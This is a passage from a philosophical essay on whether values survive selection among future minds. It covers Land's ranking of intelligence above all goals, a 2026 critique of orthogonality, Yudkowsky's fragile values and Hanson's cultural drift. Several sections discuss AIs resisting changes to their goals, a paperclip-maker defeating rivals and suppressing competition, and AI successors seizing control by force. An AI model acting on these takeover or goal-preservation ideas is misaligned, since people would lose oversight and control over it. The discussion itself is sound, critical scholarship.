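Greater intelligence helps with nearly every other task, so Land ranks it above all other goals. He argues that a mind that works to improve its own intelligence will outcompete any mind held back by an outside goal. He also thinks that no mind becomes highly intelligent unless it wants to think, and that such a mind cannot examine everything else while leaving its own goals unexamined.

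People object that humanity would be doomed if AIs pursued only these drives. Land answers that this objection expresses a fear and proves nothing. He is right that a terrible outcome can happen, but it would still be terrible even if nothing could have prevented it.

His history of values also supports his view less than it seems to. If people often come to value means for their own sake, we should expect them to have many different ends, and they do, including food, money, gossip and chess. Air is useful for nearly everything we do, but hardly anyone makes breathing their goal in life, so the most useful means need not become the only end.

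### Gandhi's pill

Defenders of orthogonality often imagine someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he knows he would then kill people, and he does not want them to die. In the same way, an AI with almost any goal has a reason to prevent changes to that goal.

Land thinks this example is too easy, because Gandhi knows in advance what the pill will do. In Land's version, the pill makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent but may also change his values, perhaps radically, in ways he could understand only after taking it. Land calls the desire to take it the "will-to-think". He thinks the choice depends on whether we trust anything more than intelligence to guide us to the right action. Anyone who does, he thinks, undermines their own position, because they would have to rely on thought to defend it.

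Wei Dai replied that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for other ways to become more intelligent and choose the one least likely to subvert his values. He could first try to work out what it means to preserve or subvert a value, or study which ways of thinking tend to reach correct conclusions in philosophy. Another commenter, who thinks Land and the orthogonality thesis are both wrong, said that all this thinking would change Gandhi's values too. Dai was not sure. Some people think hard about the nature of morality, decide there are no objective moral facts, and keep the values they started with. Dai considers them overconfident, but their example shows that we don't yet know whether correct thinking would change our values.

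Whether Gandhi should trust his new values depends largely on how the pill works. If it lets him notice arguments he had missed, he may have good reason to trust them. But if it happens to destroy his capacity for pity, he will be more intelligent but morally worse. Land's question covers both cases because it does not separate trusting intelligence to find the best means from trusting it to choose the ends. Gandhi can also reason, without contradicting himself, that a drug with unknown effects on his conscience is a bad bet.

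A defender of Land offered two further arguments. The first is that curiosity seems to grow with intelligence as we go from a thermostat to a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human being. This is suggestive, but five examples chosen to make the point cannot establish a law. The second is that we should be glad our early ancestors did not refuse the pill. But we are judging the change by the values it gave us, so we might be just as glad if it had made us cruel.

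### The 2026 restatement

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace turns Land's argument into a claim about which goals selection favours. Lumpenspace concedes that intelligence does not imply human morality, that strange minds are possible, including a brilliant one that wants only paperclips, and that no argument would persuade every possible mind. He or she also accepts that a system can be dangerous without being wise, and that most of the near-term danger probably comes from crude systems with access to laboratories, money and computer networks. But lumpenspace denies that we should expect a mind that keeps examining and improving itself to stay devoted to a simple goal it picked up in training.

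The reason is that such devotion puts the AI at a disadvantage. Paperclips are defined at the scale of everyday human experience, so as the AI's understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out which arrangements of matter count as paperclips. It has to keep caring about them after discovering that it does so because of an accident in its training. It also has to turn down changes that would make it more adaptable, while defending itself against rivals without these constraints. If competition is intense enough, it may lose to agents that pursue power and intelligence directly. Unlike a claw, which helps an animal in one niche, intelligence helps in almost all of them, so lumpenspace expects the winners to be minds whose goals involve getting smarter.

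The essay does not estimate how large these disadvantages are. In Shulman's example, instructions for creating happy lives hardly slowed a space probe, and a description of a paperclip is presumably much shorter. Turning down improvements could be a far larger disadvantage, but nobody has measured it. Like Shulman's civilisation, a paperclip-maker could also postpone what it wants and work on science first. lumpenspace replies that selection also tests whether a mind's motives hold up when it reflects on them and meets things it never expected. This may well be true, but it is a further claim about how minds work and would need its own evidence.

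The essay treats human history as weak evidence that goals broaden as minds grow, and accepts that people still like sugar and sex. An urge to explore the next valley has led to maps of the early universe, and the pursuit of status has led to rockets and abstract mathematics. These examples fit broadening better than they fit Land's single highest goal, though. The essay lists monasteries, animal welfare, fictional characters and strangers who died long ago among the things people came to care about, and few of these have much to do with increasing intelligence.

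Several commenters thought the essay didn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which they read as a claim about which minds somebody could build, given a deep enough understanding of intelligence. On that reading, the thesis doesn't predict which minds would arise from competition, where some goals are obviously likelier than others. A reply cited an informal poll in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. The sample is small, but it suggests that people do misunderstand the thesis.

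Other objections concerned the prediction itself. One commenter pointed to ants, which thrive because they are well adapted to their particular surroundings, and suggested that tiny artificial agents that reproduced quickly and stole useful tricks from one another might overwhelm much smarter ones. The reply was that ants are not competing with us for the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

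Another commenter argued that thinking uses energy, so selection removes any intelligence that does not pay for itself. An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose an agent with intelligence i gathers 10√i units of energy and spends i units on thinking. It has left

10√i − i

An agent's surplus energy, 10√i − i, is largest when its intelligence, i, is 25, which leaves 25 units for reproduction. An agent with an intelligence of 100 gathers 100 units, uses all of them and has nothing left to reproduce with. If a new source of energy doubles what every agent can gather, the surplus becomes 20√i − i, and the best level of intelligence rises to 100. On this account, intelligence grows as long as it keeps opening up new resources. When nothing is left to discover, it stops at whatever level leaves the largest surplus, and the winners might be the simplest machines that can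 cross space and copy themselves.

Defenders replied that intelligence also brings in energy, and that the most intelligent species on Earth controls most of the planet's resources. This is true, and the formula allows for it, but the large benefits of intelligence so far don't show that more intelligence will always be beneficial.

The most serious objection to the prediction, according to lumpenspace, is that an AI with a stupid goal needs to win only once. An AI that wanted paperclips might defeat everyone before its goal became a handicap, then prevent any new competition. The essay's answer is that a sole ruler would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it could not foresee, all of which take intelligence. In the comments, lumpenspace compares such a ruler to the British Empire, which was highly inventive at its height, then stagnated and broke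 up.

But the British Empire had rivals, and it could not make exact copies of its officials. A ruler without rivals might also stay extremely intelligent in order to make paperclips, since needing intelligence gives it no obvious reason to change its goal.

The essay lists results that would count against its argument, such as self-modifying systems protecting whatever goals they inherited, or agents that pursue intelligence regularly losing to agents with narrow goals in complex environments. Researchers could test for some of these results in artificial agents, which makes the essay's argument better than Land's.

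### What wins and what is good

Even if the prediction is right and minds devoted to increasing their own intelligence eventually control everything, we would still have to decide whether that outcome is good.

The essay doesn't promise humans a pleasant future, but it suggests that understanding, beauty and richer kinds of thought might not need human brains. That is plausible, though it leaves open whether AIs would be acceptable successors to us. In the comments, lumpenspace makes the bolder claim that a universe of paperclips would be worthless because paperclips are "dead residue", whereas the growth of intelligence and complexity is the only known process that can create new value.

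A commenter sympathetic to Land argued that holding a mind to most fixed goals would at some point stop it from getting smarter, that goodness comes from getting smarter, and that holding a mind to most fixed goals is therefore bad. The first premise is a prediction that evidence could confirm, but the second is a value judgement, which evidence about who wins can't support. When asked to imagine a being that was worth less the smarter it became, the commenter suggested an AI that tortured people, or one that killed alien civilisations to hold back progress. The commenter doubted that such cases were realistic, but offering them as answers implies caring about something besides intelligence.

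Land also argues for his conclusion from what we want. Whatever that is, he says, a superior mind would help us get it more reliably, so what we really want is that mind, which he calls Pythia after the priestess of the oracle at Delphi. In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), an openly polemical piece in the online magazine Triple Ampersand, the philosopher Reza Negarestani replies that he needs oxygen to write, but it does not follow that oxygen is what he really wants. He similarly objects that even if self-improving minds outcompete the rest, as Land claims, outcompeting a rival is not a justification. Negarestani also distinguishes a trait that winners happen to have from one that selection favoured. Hearts make a thumping noise, but animals with hearts did well because hearts pump blood. To learn anything from the winners, we would have to know which of their traits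 helped them and what the alternatives were. He adds that people design many of the environments in which selection takes place, including markets, so it is a mistake to treat the results of one kind of market as if reality itself had decided them. His own standard is that claims to authority must stay open to criticism and correction. Land could reject that standard, but he would then have trouble explaining why anyone should accept his arguments.

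The Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin also thought that evolution had a direction worth following, but for religious reasons. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published posthumously in 1955, he argued that matter tends to become more complex and that consciousness deepens as it does. He thought human thought now formed a layer around the Earth, which he called the noosphere, and he expected it to converge on a final unity, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. If he was right, evolution has a purpose, and the means argument fails at its first step. But evolution's authority would then come from God, so someone who shared Teilhard's faith would have no reason to defer to a plague, or to an economy without consciousness, merely because it had won. The biology gives his view little support, since many lineages have become simpler, and bacteria are still among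 the most successful living things without having developed anything like human thought.

### Three ways to judge by results

People who say that we should judge values by what evolution produces may mean success, meaning that whatever survives and spreads is good. This is the only reading on which evolution really is the measure, and it has strange consequences. Seventy million years ago the large dinosaurs would have counted as better than the small mammals living around them. A few million years later an asteroid would have reversed the ranking, even though no mammal had become any kinder or wiser. (Hanson's use of adaptiveness as a test of whether a culture can last is a more modest idea.)

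They may instead mean complexity or intelligence. This gives a better answer about the plague, because pathogens are simpler than the mammals they kill, but a worse one about Bostrom's economy of specialised modules, which could be more complex than any human society and have nobody in it to benefit. It also supports free competition less than Land supposes, because selection can make animals simpler, as it did when tapeworms lost their guts and many cave fish lost their eyes. If simple, fast-breeding machines began to outcompete intelligent ones, a person who valued intelligence above everything would have to try to stop them.

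Or they may mean that we should look at what evolution produces and ask how much it is worth. Most people who credit evolution with love and music are probably doing this. It requires a standard from outside the process, one that doesn't count winning as a point in the winner's favour. The people who apply the standard can still be products of evolution, just as a thermometer can show that the factory that made it is too hot. But evolution is then a means to valued things. Someone who judges it this way can favour competition as strongly as Hanson does, provided they would change their mind if the results turned bad.

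## Why should our present values be the ones that last?

We can judge what evolution produces only by standards that people hold now or could reach by thinking further. That again raises Hanson's objection to Alexander, who wants to preserve human values without saying how specific they are.

### How much would have to stay the same?

The text-loving descendants in Hanson's example have mostly lost interest in music but still enjoy other arts. Whether they have kept our values depends on how we describe those values.

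| What has to last | Have these descendants kept it? | What else would count as keeping it? |
|---|---|---|
| A taste for today's songs | No | Almost nothing |
| Love of music | Mostly not | Music that we would hate |
| Love of art, and friendship | Yes | Friends who share an art for senses we lack |
| Conscious enjoyment | Yes | Endless pleasant sensations, with no art or friends |
| The wish to reproduce | Yes | A machine whose only goal is to copy itself |

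Particular tastes are poor candidates for preservation. If people in 1800 had made theirs permanent, nobody would have invented jazz. People's tastes also change during their lives, usually without their feeling that they have lost anything important.

Hanson thinks descendants who valued reproduction directly would never need to change their values again, but that value would last only because so little is needed to satisfy it. Someone who loves music or cares about friends would get nothing they wanted from a universe full of self-copying machines.

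There is no obvious place to stop between these extremes. If Alexander says that art must survive, Hanson can ask why any absorbing activity that people do for its own sake, such as chess, wouldn't be enough. The boundary is therefore vague, but it can still separate clear cases, just as some men are clearly bald even though no exact number of hairs makes a man bald.

People also don't have to choose a single level. A person might care enormously about consciousness, a good deal about art and a little about music. Losing music would then be a real but small loss. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) describes a similar case, in which people lose the capacity for sexual pleasure but become better at enjoying intellectual pleasure. Nebel thinks we could reasonably regret this even if they felt better overall. Hanson could agree and still refuse to risk everything to save music.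 He and Alexander need to settle how much of the future's value would disappear at each level.

### Could the loss of one value ruin the rest?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks losing even one of our values could be disastrous. In *Value is Fragile*, he argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human morals, and the standards by which we revise them, reliably and in detail. He doesn't want the future to look like the present, though. If things go right, he expects a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, and he would be glad of it.

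Yudkowsky imagines three minds that each have almost all of our values but lack one. The first lacks boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. The second wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He isn't sure the third mind is possible, because he doesn't fully understand consciousness.

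In these cases the parts of value behave more like numbers we multiply than numbers we add. If a good future were the sum of ten equally important parts, losing one would remove a tenth of the total. If it were their product, losing one would leave nothing, and reducing each part to 90 per cent would leave about 35 per cent. Yudkowsky says that more than one possible loss would destroy everything, but that not every loss would.

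This partly answers Hanson. The values that most need to last are those without which the others would be pointless, however abstract or specific they are. Elsewhere Yudkowsky puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of such things. Music isn't an obvious candidate, so Yudkowsky could be as calm as Hanson about losing it.

Selection can favor exploration because animals that explore find better food, but Yudkowsky argues that this kind of exploration stops once it has found a good option, so selection may not give us boredom. Suppose a man will eat a thousand more dinners in a town with twenty restaurants. If he only wants good food, he might try each restaurant twice and then eat at the best one for the remaining 960 nights. Most people would want a change long before that, because they like variety for its own sake. Millidge's argument about curiosity supports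 exploring to find something better much more than it supports exploring for the sake of variety.

The weak point in the essay is its picture of how values are lost. Each of the three minds has the power to remake everything and pursues its remaining values to the extreme. Critics have pointed out that this fits a single AI that takes over quickly much better than it fits many competitors, none of which can remake the world alone. Yudkowsky also considers evolved creatures more likely than badly designed AIs to share human traits. In the discussion of his essay, he rated an evolved alien species as likely to have something like pleasure and pain, with a moderate chance of human-like boredom. He gave an AI whose only goal was making paperclips a moderate chance of the first and a low chance of the second.

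So the argument supports Alexander less than it first seems to. It gives us a strong reason to want our most important values to survive, but also a reason to be wary of his remedy, because a Gardener missing one value is the kind of mind Yudkowsky describes.

### Keeping what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. Cohen thinks a curator who happily melted down a fine statue to make a slightly better one would be treating the old statue as a mere container for beauty. He calls his conservatism "an expensive taste", because it means accepting less value overall to avoid destroying valuable things.

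Cohen gives three grounds for the bias. We can value a thing as the particular thing it is, we can value it for its relation to us, as with a grandmother's ring, and we have to accept some things as given rather than try to shape everything. The bias isn't absolute, as a review of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* makes clear. A sufficiently better statue might justify melting the old one.

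In Hanson's example, this is a reason to keep music going even if the new arts of text turn out to be somewhat better. It doesn't justify keeping an old practice like slavery, because Cohen wants to conserve only what has value, and age alone doesn't give a practice value.

*Question of Conservatism* (2008), a blog post on Cohen's argument, points out that none of us would swap the people we love for strangers we would get on with even better. The post takes this as evidence that love distorts our preferences, which is fortunate but not strictly rational, and questions whether we should turn that distortion into a principle about everything valuable.

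Nebel doubts that Cohen's principle protects the right things. We feel no duty to preserve a chalk drawing on a pavement forever, and someone enjoying a pleasant sensation has no reason to refuse a slightly better one. He also imagines that All Souls, an Oxford college that Cohen loved, starts admitting undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. If the new college had any value of its own, the principle would give us a reason to keep it that way and no reason to restore the old one.

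Cohen's principle would likewise give Hanson's descendants a reason to protect their new arts once they had grown attached to them, even against a revival of music that would crowd those arts out. The principle gives each generation a reason to look after what it has inherited, but no reason to think that its own inheritance is the one that should last.

Nebel proposes conserving things whose lives can go well or badly, out of concern for their good. This would protect people, and perhaps animals, from being replaced by happier substitutes. It would do much less to protect a form of art that people had stopped enjoying.

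### Taking our own side

Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, thought we need no outside justification for favouring human beings. In *The Human Prejudice*, he denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which humanity is important or unimportant. He argues that people who favour humans are saying that humans matter more to us, which is hardly surprising, and not that humans matter more to the universe.

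Critics call this speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams thinks the two work differently. Racists who were challenged to justify themselves usually gave further reasons, such as a supposed lack of intelligence, which were false and served to keep the system going. But when we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without needing to know anything more about them. If a critic says that we should care about self-awareness or rationality instead, Williams asks why, since we value human beings as well as those traits, and neither value is built into the universe.

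Williams then imagines the arrival of kind, reasonable aliens who have run peaceful societies far more successfully than we have. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our customs. Perhaps they even conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Someone who accepts only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree with them. Williams thinks the only question left at this point is whose side you are on.

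The philosopher Peter Singer answered that he is on the side that does what is right. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would find no alternative to removing humanity. But if one did, he says, we should reject our tribal instinct and accept the verdict. Grau (2016) reports this reply in *A Sensible Speciesism?* and sees no argument that would settle the disagreement between Singer and Williams, because each is willing to accept what the other finds absurd.

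Another critic, Julian Savulescu, calls species membership arbitrary. He imagines discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, so he concludes that species does not matter to us. Grau replies that the ordinary idea of a human being is not a biologist's idea and would cover both halves of the population. If Grau is right, loyalty to humanity could include uploads and perhaps one day some AIs that had lived among us. It would then be much less clear whom the loyalty excludes.

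Williams's argument is a good reply to anyone who says that we must prove our worth to the universe before we may defend ourselves. But loyalty to human beings isn't the same as loyalty to their present values. The descendants Hanson describes are still human. A Gardener who kept them fond of music against their own inclinations would be imposing values on them that they don't share, much as Williams's aliens would impose theirs on us.

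### What if earlier generations had fixed their values?

Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature. For most of recorded history, many societies accepted slavery and gave husbands authority over their wives. If one of those societies had been able to make its values permanent, it would probably have preserved both institutions, and its leaders would have felt as sure of their values as we do of ours. We are presumably wrong about something too, perhaps how we treat animals, and making our values permanent would prevent us from correcting it.

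Yudkowsky tries to avoid this by including the standards we use to correct ourselves in what we pass on. He says that people who abandon an old rule for a better one do so because of a higher standard they already hold. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, argued this way in an 1852 speech. He praised the principles of the Declaration of Independence and condemned the United States for denying them to slaves. If an earlier generation had fixed those principles but left its practices open to change, Douglass could still have made his argument.

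It would have had to choose the right principles, though. A slaveholder asked for his deepest values might have named the right to property, or obedience to scripture as he read it. So Hanson's problem about levels of abstraction returns in a more dangerous form. If we preserve values that are too specific, we preserve our mistakes with them, but if the values are general enough to allow any correction, they may also allow nearly any change for the worse.

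The history of slavery is a good argument against freezing values, but it does not support letting competition choose them. Slavery survived thousands of years of competition between states, and many of the winners practised it.

### Reflection and selection

Suppose opponents of slavery go from 10 to 90 per cent of the population in two countries. In the first, people listen to former slaves, notice that their own principles condemn what they are doing, and change their minds. In the second, nobody changes their mind, but the opponents have larger families and their children agree with them. Only in the first country does the change come from people learning something about slavery.

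Moral progress seems to have involved reflection, competition and a lot of force. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 after two decades of pamphlets and petitions. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the economic decline of the West Indian plantations mattered more than humanitarian feeling. Seymour Drescher answered in 1977 that the trade was still profitable when Parliament ended it. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people won their freedom by revolt. In the United States, slavery ended through a civil war won by the Union, which had more people and more factories.

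Votes for women are harder to attribute to selection. New Zealand's parliament, elected only by men, gave women the vote in 1893. That was far too soon after the campaign began for supporters to have outbred opponents. Changed minds and political pressure explain the reform much better.

People probably came to recognise that these institutions were wrong mainly through reflection, but whether that recognition had any effect at a given time and place often depended on power. If free societies had been much poorer and weaker than slave societies, the argument against slavery would have been just as good, but it might not have prevailed. People who want moral progress to continue therefore have a reason to care about competition, even if they don't think winning is evidence of being right.

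Hanson's example of the musicians shows that people can also lose a value by getting out of the habit. Nobody talks their descendants out of music, and music lovers need not have fewer children. Whether we should mind the loss probably depends on whether those descendants could still take an interest in music if they came across it and thought about what they were missing.

### Can reflection be trusted?

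The distinction between reflection and selection matters less if selection has already shaped the way we reflect. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that it has. Her argument is a problem for realists, who hold that some truths about value don't depend on anyone's attitudes.

A realist can reply that reflection corrects for the influence of evolution, as a sailor with a compass corrects for wind and tides. Street answers that we can only test a value judgement against our other value judgements and the facts. If evolution pushed our starting judgements off course, the judgements we use to correct them are off course too.

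A realist can instead say that evolution made us good at recognising moral truths because recognising them helped our ancestors survive. Street thinks this is bad science. Judging that we should help those who help us works like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Both link a situation to a response that tended to help our ancestors leave more descendants, and the judgement would have helped whether or not it was true. This explanation is simpler because it does not need independent moral truths.

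In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the realist by arguing that the three main objections to the idea that evolution tracked moral truth all fail. Even if he is right about our ancestors, selection among uploads or AIs might not track moral truth. Our ancestors benefited from being fair to their neighbours in a small band, but a mind that can copy itself may not.

If values depend on the creatures that hold them, as Street concludes, ours could have been very different. Had we evolved more like lions, she suggests, men might often have felt that killing another man's children was called for, and women might not have held it against them. Their philosophers would have reasoned from those attitudes. On this view we can still say that abolishing slavery was progress, because that judgment follows from values we hold and from values many slaveholders said they held.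 But we can't say that any intelligent creature would have to agree.

This weakens the case for our values only if they need universal agreement. A woman who cares about kindness wants her grandchildren to be kind, and she doesn't need other animals to agree. For the same reason, she can welcome changes that build on what she cares about, such as her grandchildren concluding that kindness should extend to fish, and resist changes that don't, such as kindness disappearing because cruel people had more children.

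In practice, reflection and selection can be hard to separate. If people who question their values earn less, or have fewer children who take after them, competition will gradually remove the habit of questioning. The people who remain may be satisfied with their values, but that would be little evidence that the values are good. So someone who trusts reflection more than selection has to protect the conditions for reflection, including free time and the freedom to disagree.

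### What should we ask of an AI successor?

In 2015, according to press reports, Google's cofounder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Alexander says he could take either side of the quarrel, depending on what the digital life was like. He could accept robots with hopes and dreams, political squabbles and monuments to their ancestors, even if humans eventually died out peacefully, but not an unconscious paperclip-maker that killed everyone.

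His first requirement is consciousness, which he and Carlsmith both think the winners of a competition might lack. He would also be more willing to accept a society of distinct individuals than a single hive mind. He wants art, philosophy and curiosity to continue. Even a paperclip-maker would study physics, because it helps with making paperclips, but it might have no use for art.

This comes close to the answer Hanson had asked for. For Alexander, the robots' art need not make sense to us, any more than *Ulysses* would to a caveman, as long as it is art. He notes that music may be an accidental by-product of how human brains work, and so might not appear in other minds. He hopes for art and curiosity in general, which suggests he could accept the loss of music.

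A utilitarian might find these requirements snobbish and ask why, if the successors feel great joy, it should matter whether the joy comes from art or how many individuals share it. According to *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, think highly of futures filled with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Yudkowsky would see this as one of his empty futures, because a mind can feel that it has helped a friend when there is no friend. They disagree about whether pleasure is what makes a life good or only a sign that it is going well, which neither evolution nor computer science can settle.

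The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wants the future to resemble us much more closely. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, he argues that a future has moral worth for us only if we can recognise it as human. Murder, for instance, might mean nothing to a digital mind that can make endless copies of itself, so our ethics would give us no way to judge its life. This is a good reason not to predict confidently that strange futures will be wonderful. But if we can't judge a life, we can't know that it is worthless either, and Hoel's rule would exclude the strange and happy civilisation that Yudkowsky hopes for.

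Biological descent matters less than it seems to in deciding who counts as an heir. People love adopted children as their own, and a writer may feel closer to her readers than to a son who rejects everything she believes. If upbringing and shared culture can make someone an heir, an AI that learned from human writing has some claim to be one. The claim is not very strong, because it is possible to learn a great deal from people and still harm them.

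Williams would start from loyalty instead of a list of traits. *It's OK to be biased towards humans* makes a similar argument about AI art, suggesting that artists would still object to AIs replacing them even if the AIs truly learned from art and had been trained legally. The two sides in the usual dispute disagree about whether AIs have some human-like property, but both assume that this property decides whether AIs deserve the same treatment as people. Someone who takes Williams's view could grant an AI every trait on Alexander's list and still prefer that the future belong to humans.

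Alexander is also drawn to this view, but mainly because of rights. If an alien fleet were coming to kill us and take the Earth, he would want us to fight back, however conscious and cultured the aliens were. He compares this to Native Americans resisting English colonists, which nobody would call racist. He would more readily accept a successor that respected life, liberty and property than one that took over by force. He doesn't expect people to avoid the problem by merging with AI. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone, but now the human adds nothing.

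Other writers put more weight on what the successor can do. Land ranks intelligence above everything else. Daniel Faggella, unlike Williams, thinks a posthuman mind could earn the right to steer the future. He interviews researchers about what would make a "worthy successor", and in his own writing he stresses consciousness and the capacity to keep developing new powers and forms of life.

In the episode *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson tells Faggella that humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that made earlier civilisations robust. He expects our world order to collapse, unless it changes radically, and a more adaptive one to replace it. Alexander has good reason to accept Hanson's condition that a successor be adaptive, because one that cannot adapt will not keep art, consciousness or anything else going for long. But adaptiveness cannot be the only condition, because a swarm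 of unconscious machines might adapt better than anyone.

Carlsmith doubted in 2025 that the other traits would come with capability, while lumpenspace was more hopeful in 2026. If lumpenspace is right, we could ask mainly for intelligence and expect some of those traits to follow. Nobody has shown that they would, and Alexander doesn't expect the kind of AI he could accept to appear by default.

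Alexander's requirements may also conflict with Hanson's. An AI that refuses to take land by force is a better heir by Alexander's standards, but it could lose everything to one that is willing to, unless its allies or defences are strong enough to deter an attack.

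## Do values stay put when selection weakens?

Even with no rivals to attack it, an heir might lose its values. Robin Hanson thinks rich societies are already losing theirs. He argues that shared norms have begun to drift because war, famine and disease now destroy very few cultures. In Nothing Human's interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says that the first function of natural selection is to stop things from getting worse, though people usually think of it as a way of making them better.

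### Hanson's argument

People can change some habits on their own, such as what they eat for breakfast, but they have to change others together. An employee can't ignore the company's rules on paperwork, so those rules improve mainly when companies with good rules drive out companies with bad ones. Hanson thinks norms about marriage, education and government likewise improve mainly through selection among whole cultures. Paying people for their organs is an extreme case because only Iran allows it, which leaves selection almost no variety to act on.

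He supports this with two comparisons. More of today's living things descend from ancestors in fragmented habitats, such as coral reefs and rainforests, than from ancestors in large uniform ones, and industries with many small firms innovate more than industries with a few big ones. The first comparison is weaker than it looks, because a habitat that keeps splitting populations will produce many species even if none of them is especially well adapted.

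*Our Big Oops*, on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer well enough for its speed. Hanson thinks four conditions kept cultures on the road in 1700 and that all four have since worsened.

| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, and one elite culture that spans them |
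| Selection | War, famine or disease soon removes a culture with harmful norms | Such a culture survives, but may have fewer children |
| Pace of outside change | World population doubles in about 1,000 years | The world economy doubles in under 20 years |
| Change from within | Most people try to keep old norms | Activists gain status by changing them |

People deliberately eliminated much of the variety. In the late nineteenth century, for example, the French state forced a common language on its many peasant cultures. Secondary schools and colleges later brought young people together, and they formed movements to change how everyone lived. Hanson complains that activists choose their causes for reasons that have little to do with whether a culture will last, though he does not object to changing norms as such.

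He adds in *Abstraction Worsens Drift* that modern people rely more on abstract ideals and less on specific rituals. These ideals work better than rituals in a changing world, but people copy them less accurately. A child can copy a ritual exactly, but has to work out an ideal such as fairness from examples, and each child works it out a little differently.

Hanson calls the result "cultural drift", using "drift" more broadly than biologists do. He includes random change, deliberate campaigns, and a predictable return to forager habits, such as more leisure and travel and less religion and self-control. He thinks these habits come more naturally to us than the ones farmers had to learn.

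### A norm that wanders

A simple model shows why a norm needs correction to stay in place. Suppose a norm starts at the level at which a society sustains itself, then moves up or down by 1 at random each generation. Some of the steps cancel out, so its typical distance from the start (the root mean square) after t generations is √t. This distance is 10 after 100 generations and 20 after 400, and it keeps growing.

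Now suppose that in each generation selection removes a tenth of the deviation before the next random step:

x′ = 0.9x ± 1

The average squared distance, V, settles where V = 0.81V + 1, so V is about 5.3 and the typical distance is about 2.3. If selection removes only a hundredth of the deviation instead of a tenth, the typical distance eventually settles near 7.

Outside change makes it harder for a norm to stay near the best level. Suppose new technology moves that level one step in the same direction every generation. A norm that closes a tenth of its gap each generation will trail by about 10 steps on average, while one that closes only a hundredth will trail by about 100.

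Variety matters because selection needs differences to act on. After 100 generations without correction, a norm has about a 24 per cent chance of being within two steps of where it started. If a culture depends on five such norms, the chance that all five are still that close is less than one in a thousand, so a single culture will almost certainly see at least one drift further. Among 100,000 independent cultures, about 73 would still have all five within two steps, and these could replace the others.

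The model also counts against part of Hanson's explanation. A century is about four generations, and over that time a norm typically moves 2 steps without correction and 1.7 steps with it. Weaker selection alone therefore can't explain much of the change since 1900, unless norms take many steps within a generation, as fashions do. Most of the change must have come from larger steps, or from steps mostly in the same direction.

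Selection also pulls a norm towards the level that spreads best, which may not be the level anyone values. Suppose a society starts with a norm it likes, 8 steps from the level that spreads best. After 25 generations without selection, the norm will typically be 5 steps from where people wanted it. With selection, it will be nearly 8 steps away and will stay at about that distance.

### Falling birth rates

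Hanson's main evidence is fertility, since a culture whose members have few children shrinks unless it keeps attracting outsiders. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* estimated 2.3 births per woman worldwide, down from 3.3 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to keep its size in the long run without migration, and more than half of all countries and areas were below that. According to N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*, those countries and areas contain 68 per cent of the world's people. The UN expected the world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

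The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think fertility has fallen further than the UN estimates. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that they put the 2026 global rate at 2.19 or lower, against the UN's 2.23. They estimate that replacement requires a rate of about 2.20 worldwide, so humanity may already be below it, though they accept that the gap is within the margin of error. They expect the population to peak at around nine billion in about 2056. If Thailand's rate stayed at its 2025 level of 0.87, each generation of Thais would be about 40 per cent as large as the one before.

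So a large share of humanity now lives in ways that produce too few children to replace the current population. It is less clear that Hanson has found the cause. Weil (2024), in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, lists several others, including the growing rewards for education, the move to cities, state pensions, better contraception and wider opportunities for women. Hanson could accept all of these and still be puzzled that so many cultural trends lower fertility at once and nothing has pushed the other way.

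A single worldwide cause looks less likely given Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They studied 236 countries since 1950 and found that the part of the fertility trend common to all of them peaked in 1978. Separate national trends, 219 of them downward, now drive the decline. The fall has also been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, whom one would not expect to follow a global elite most closely. A shared culture that reached different countries at different times might still produce this pattern. The two economists conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap.

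Hanson suspects drift also explains increased mental illness and drug addiction, overcomplicated laws, and excessive spending on schools and medicine. These may be real problems, but it's much harder to show that they make a culture less likely to last.

### What Hanson expects to happen

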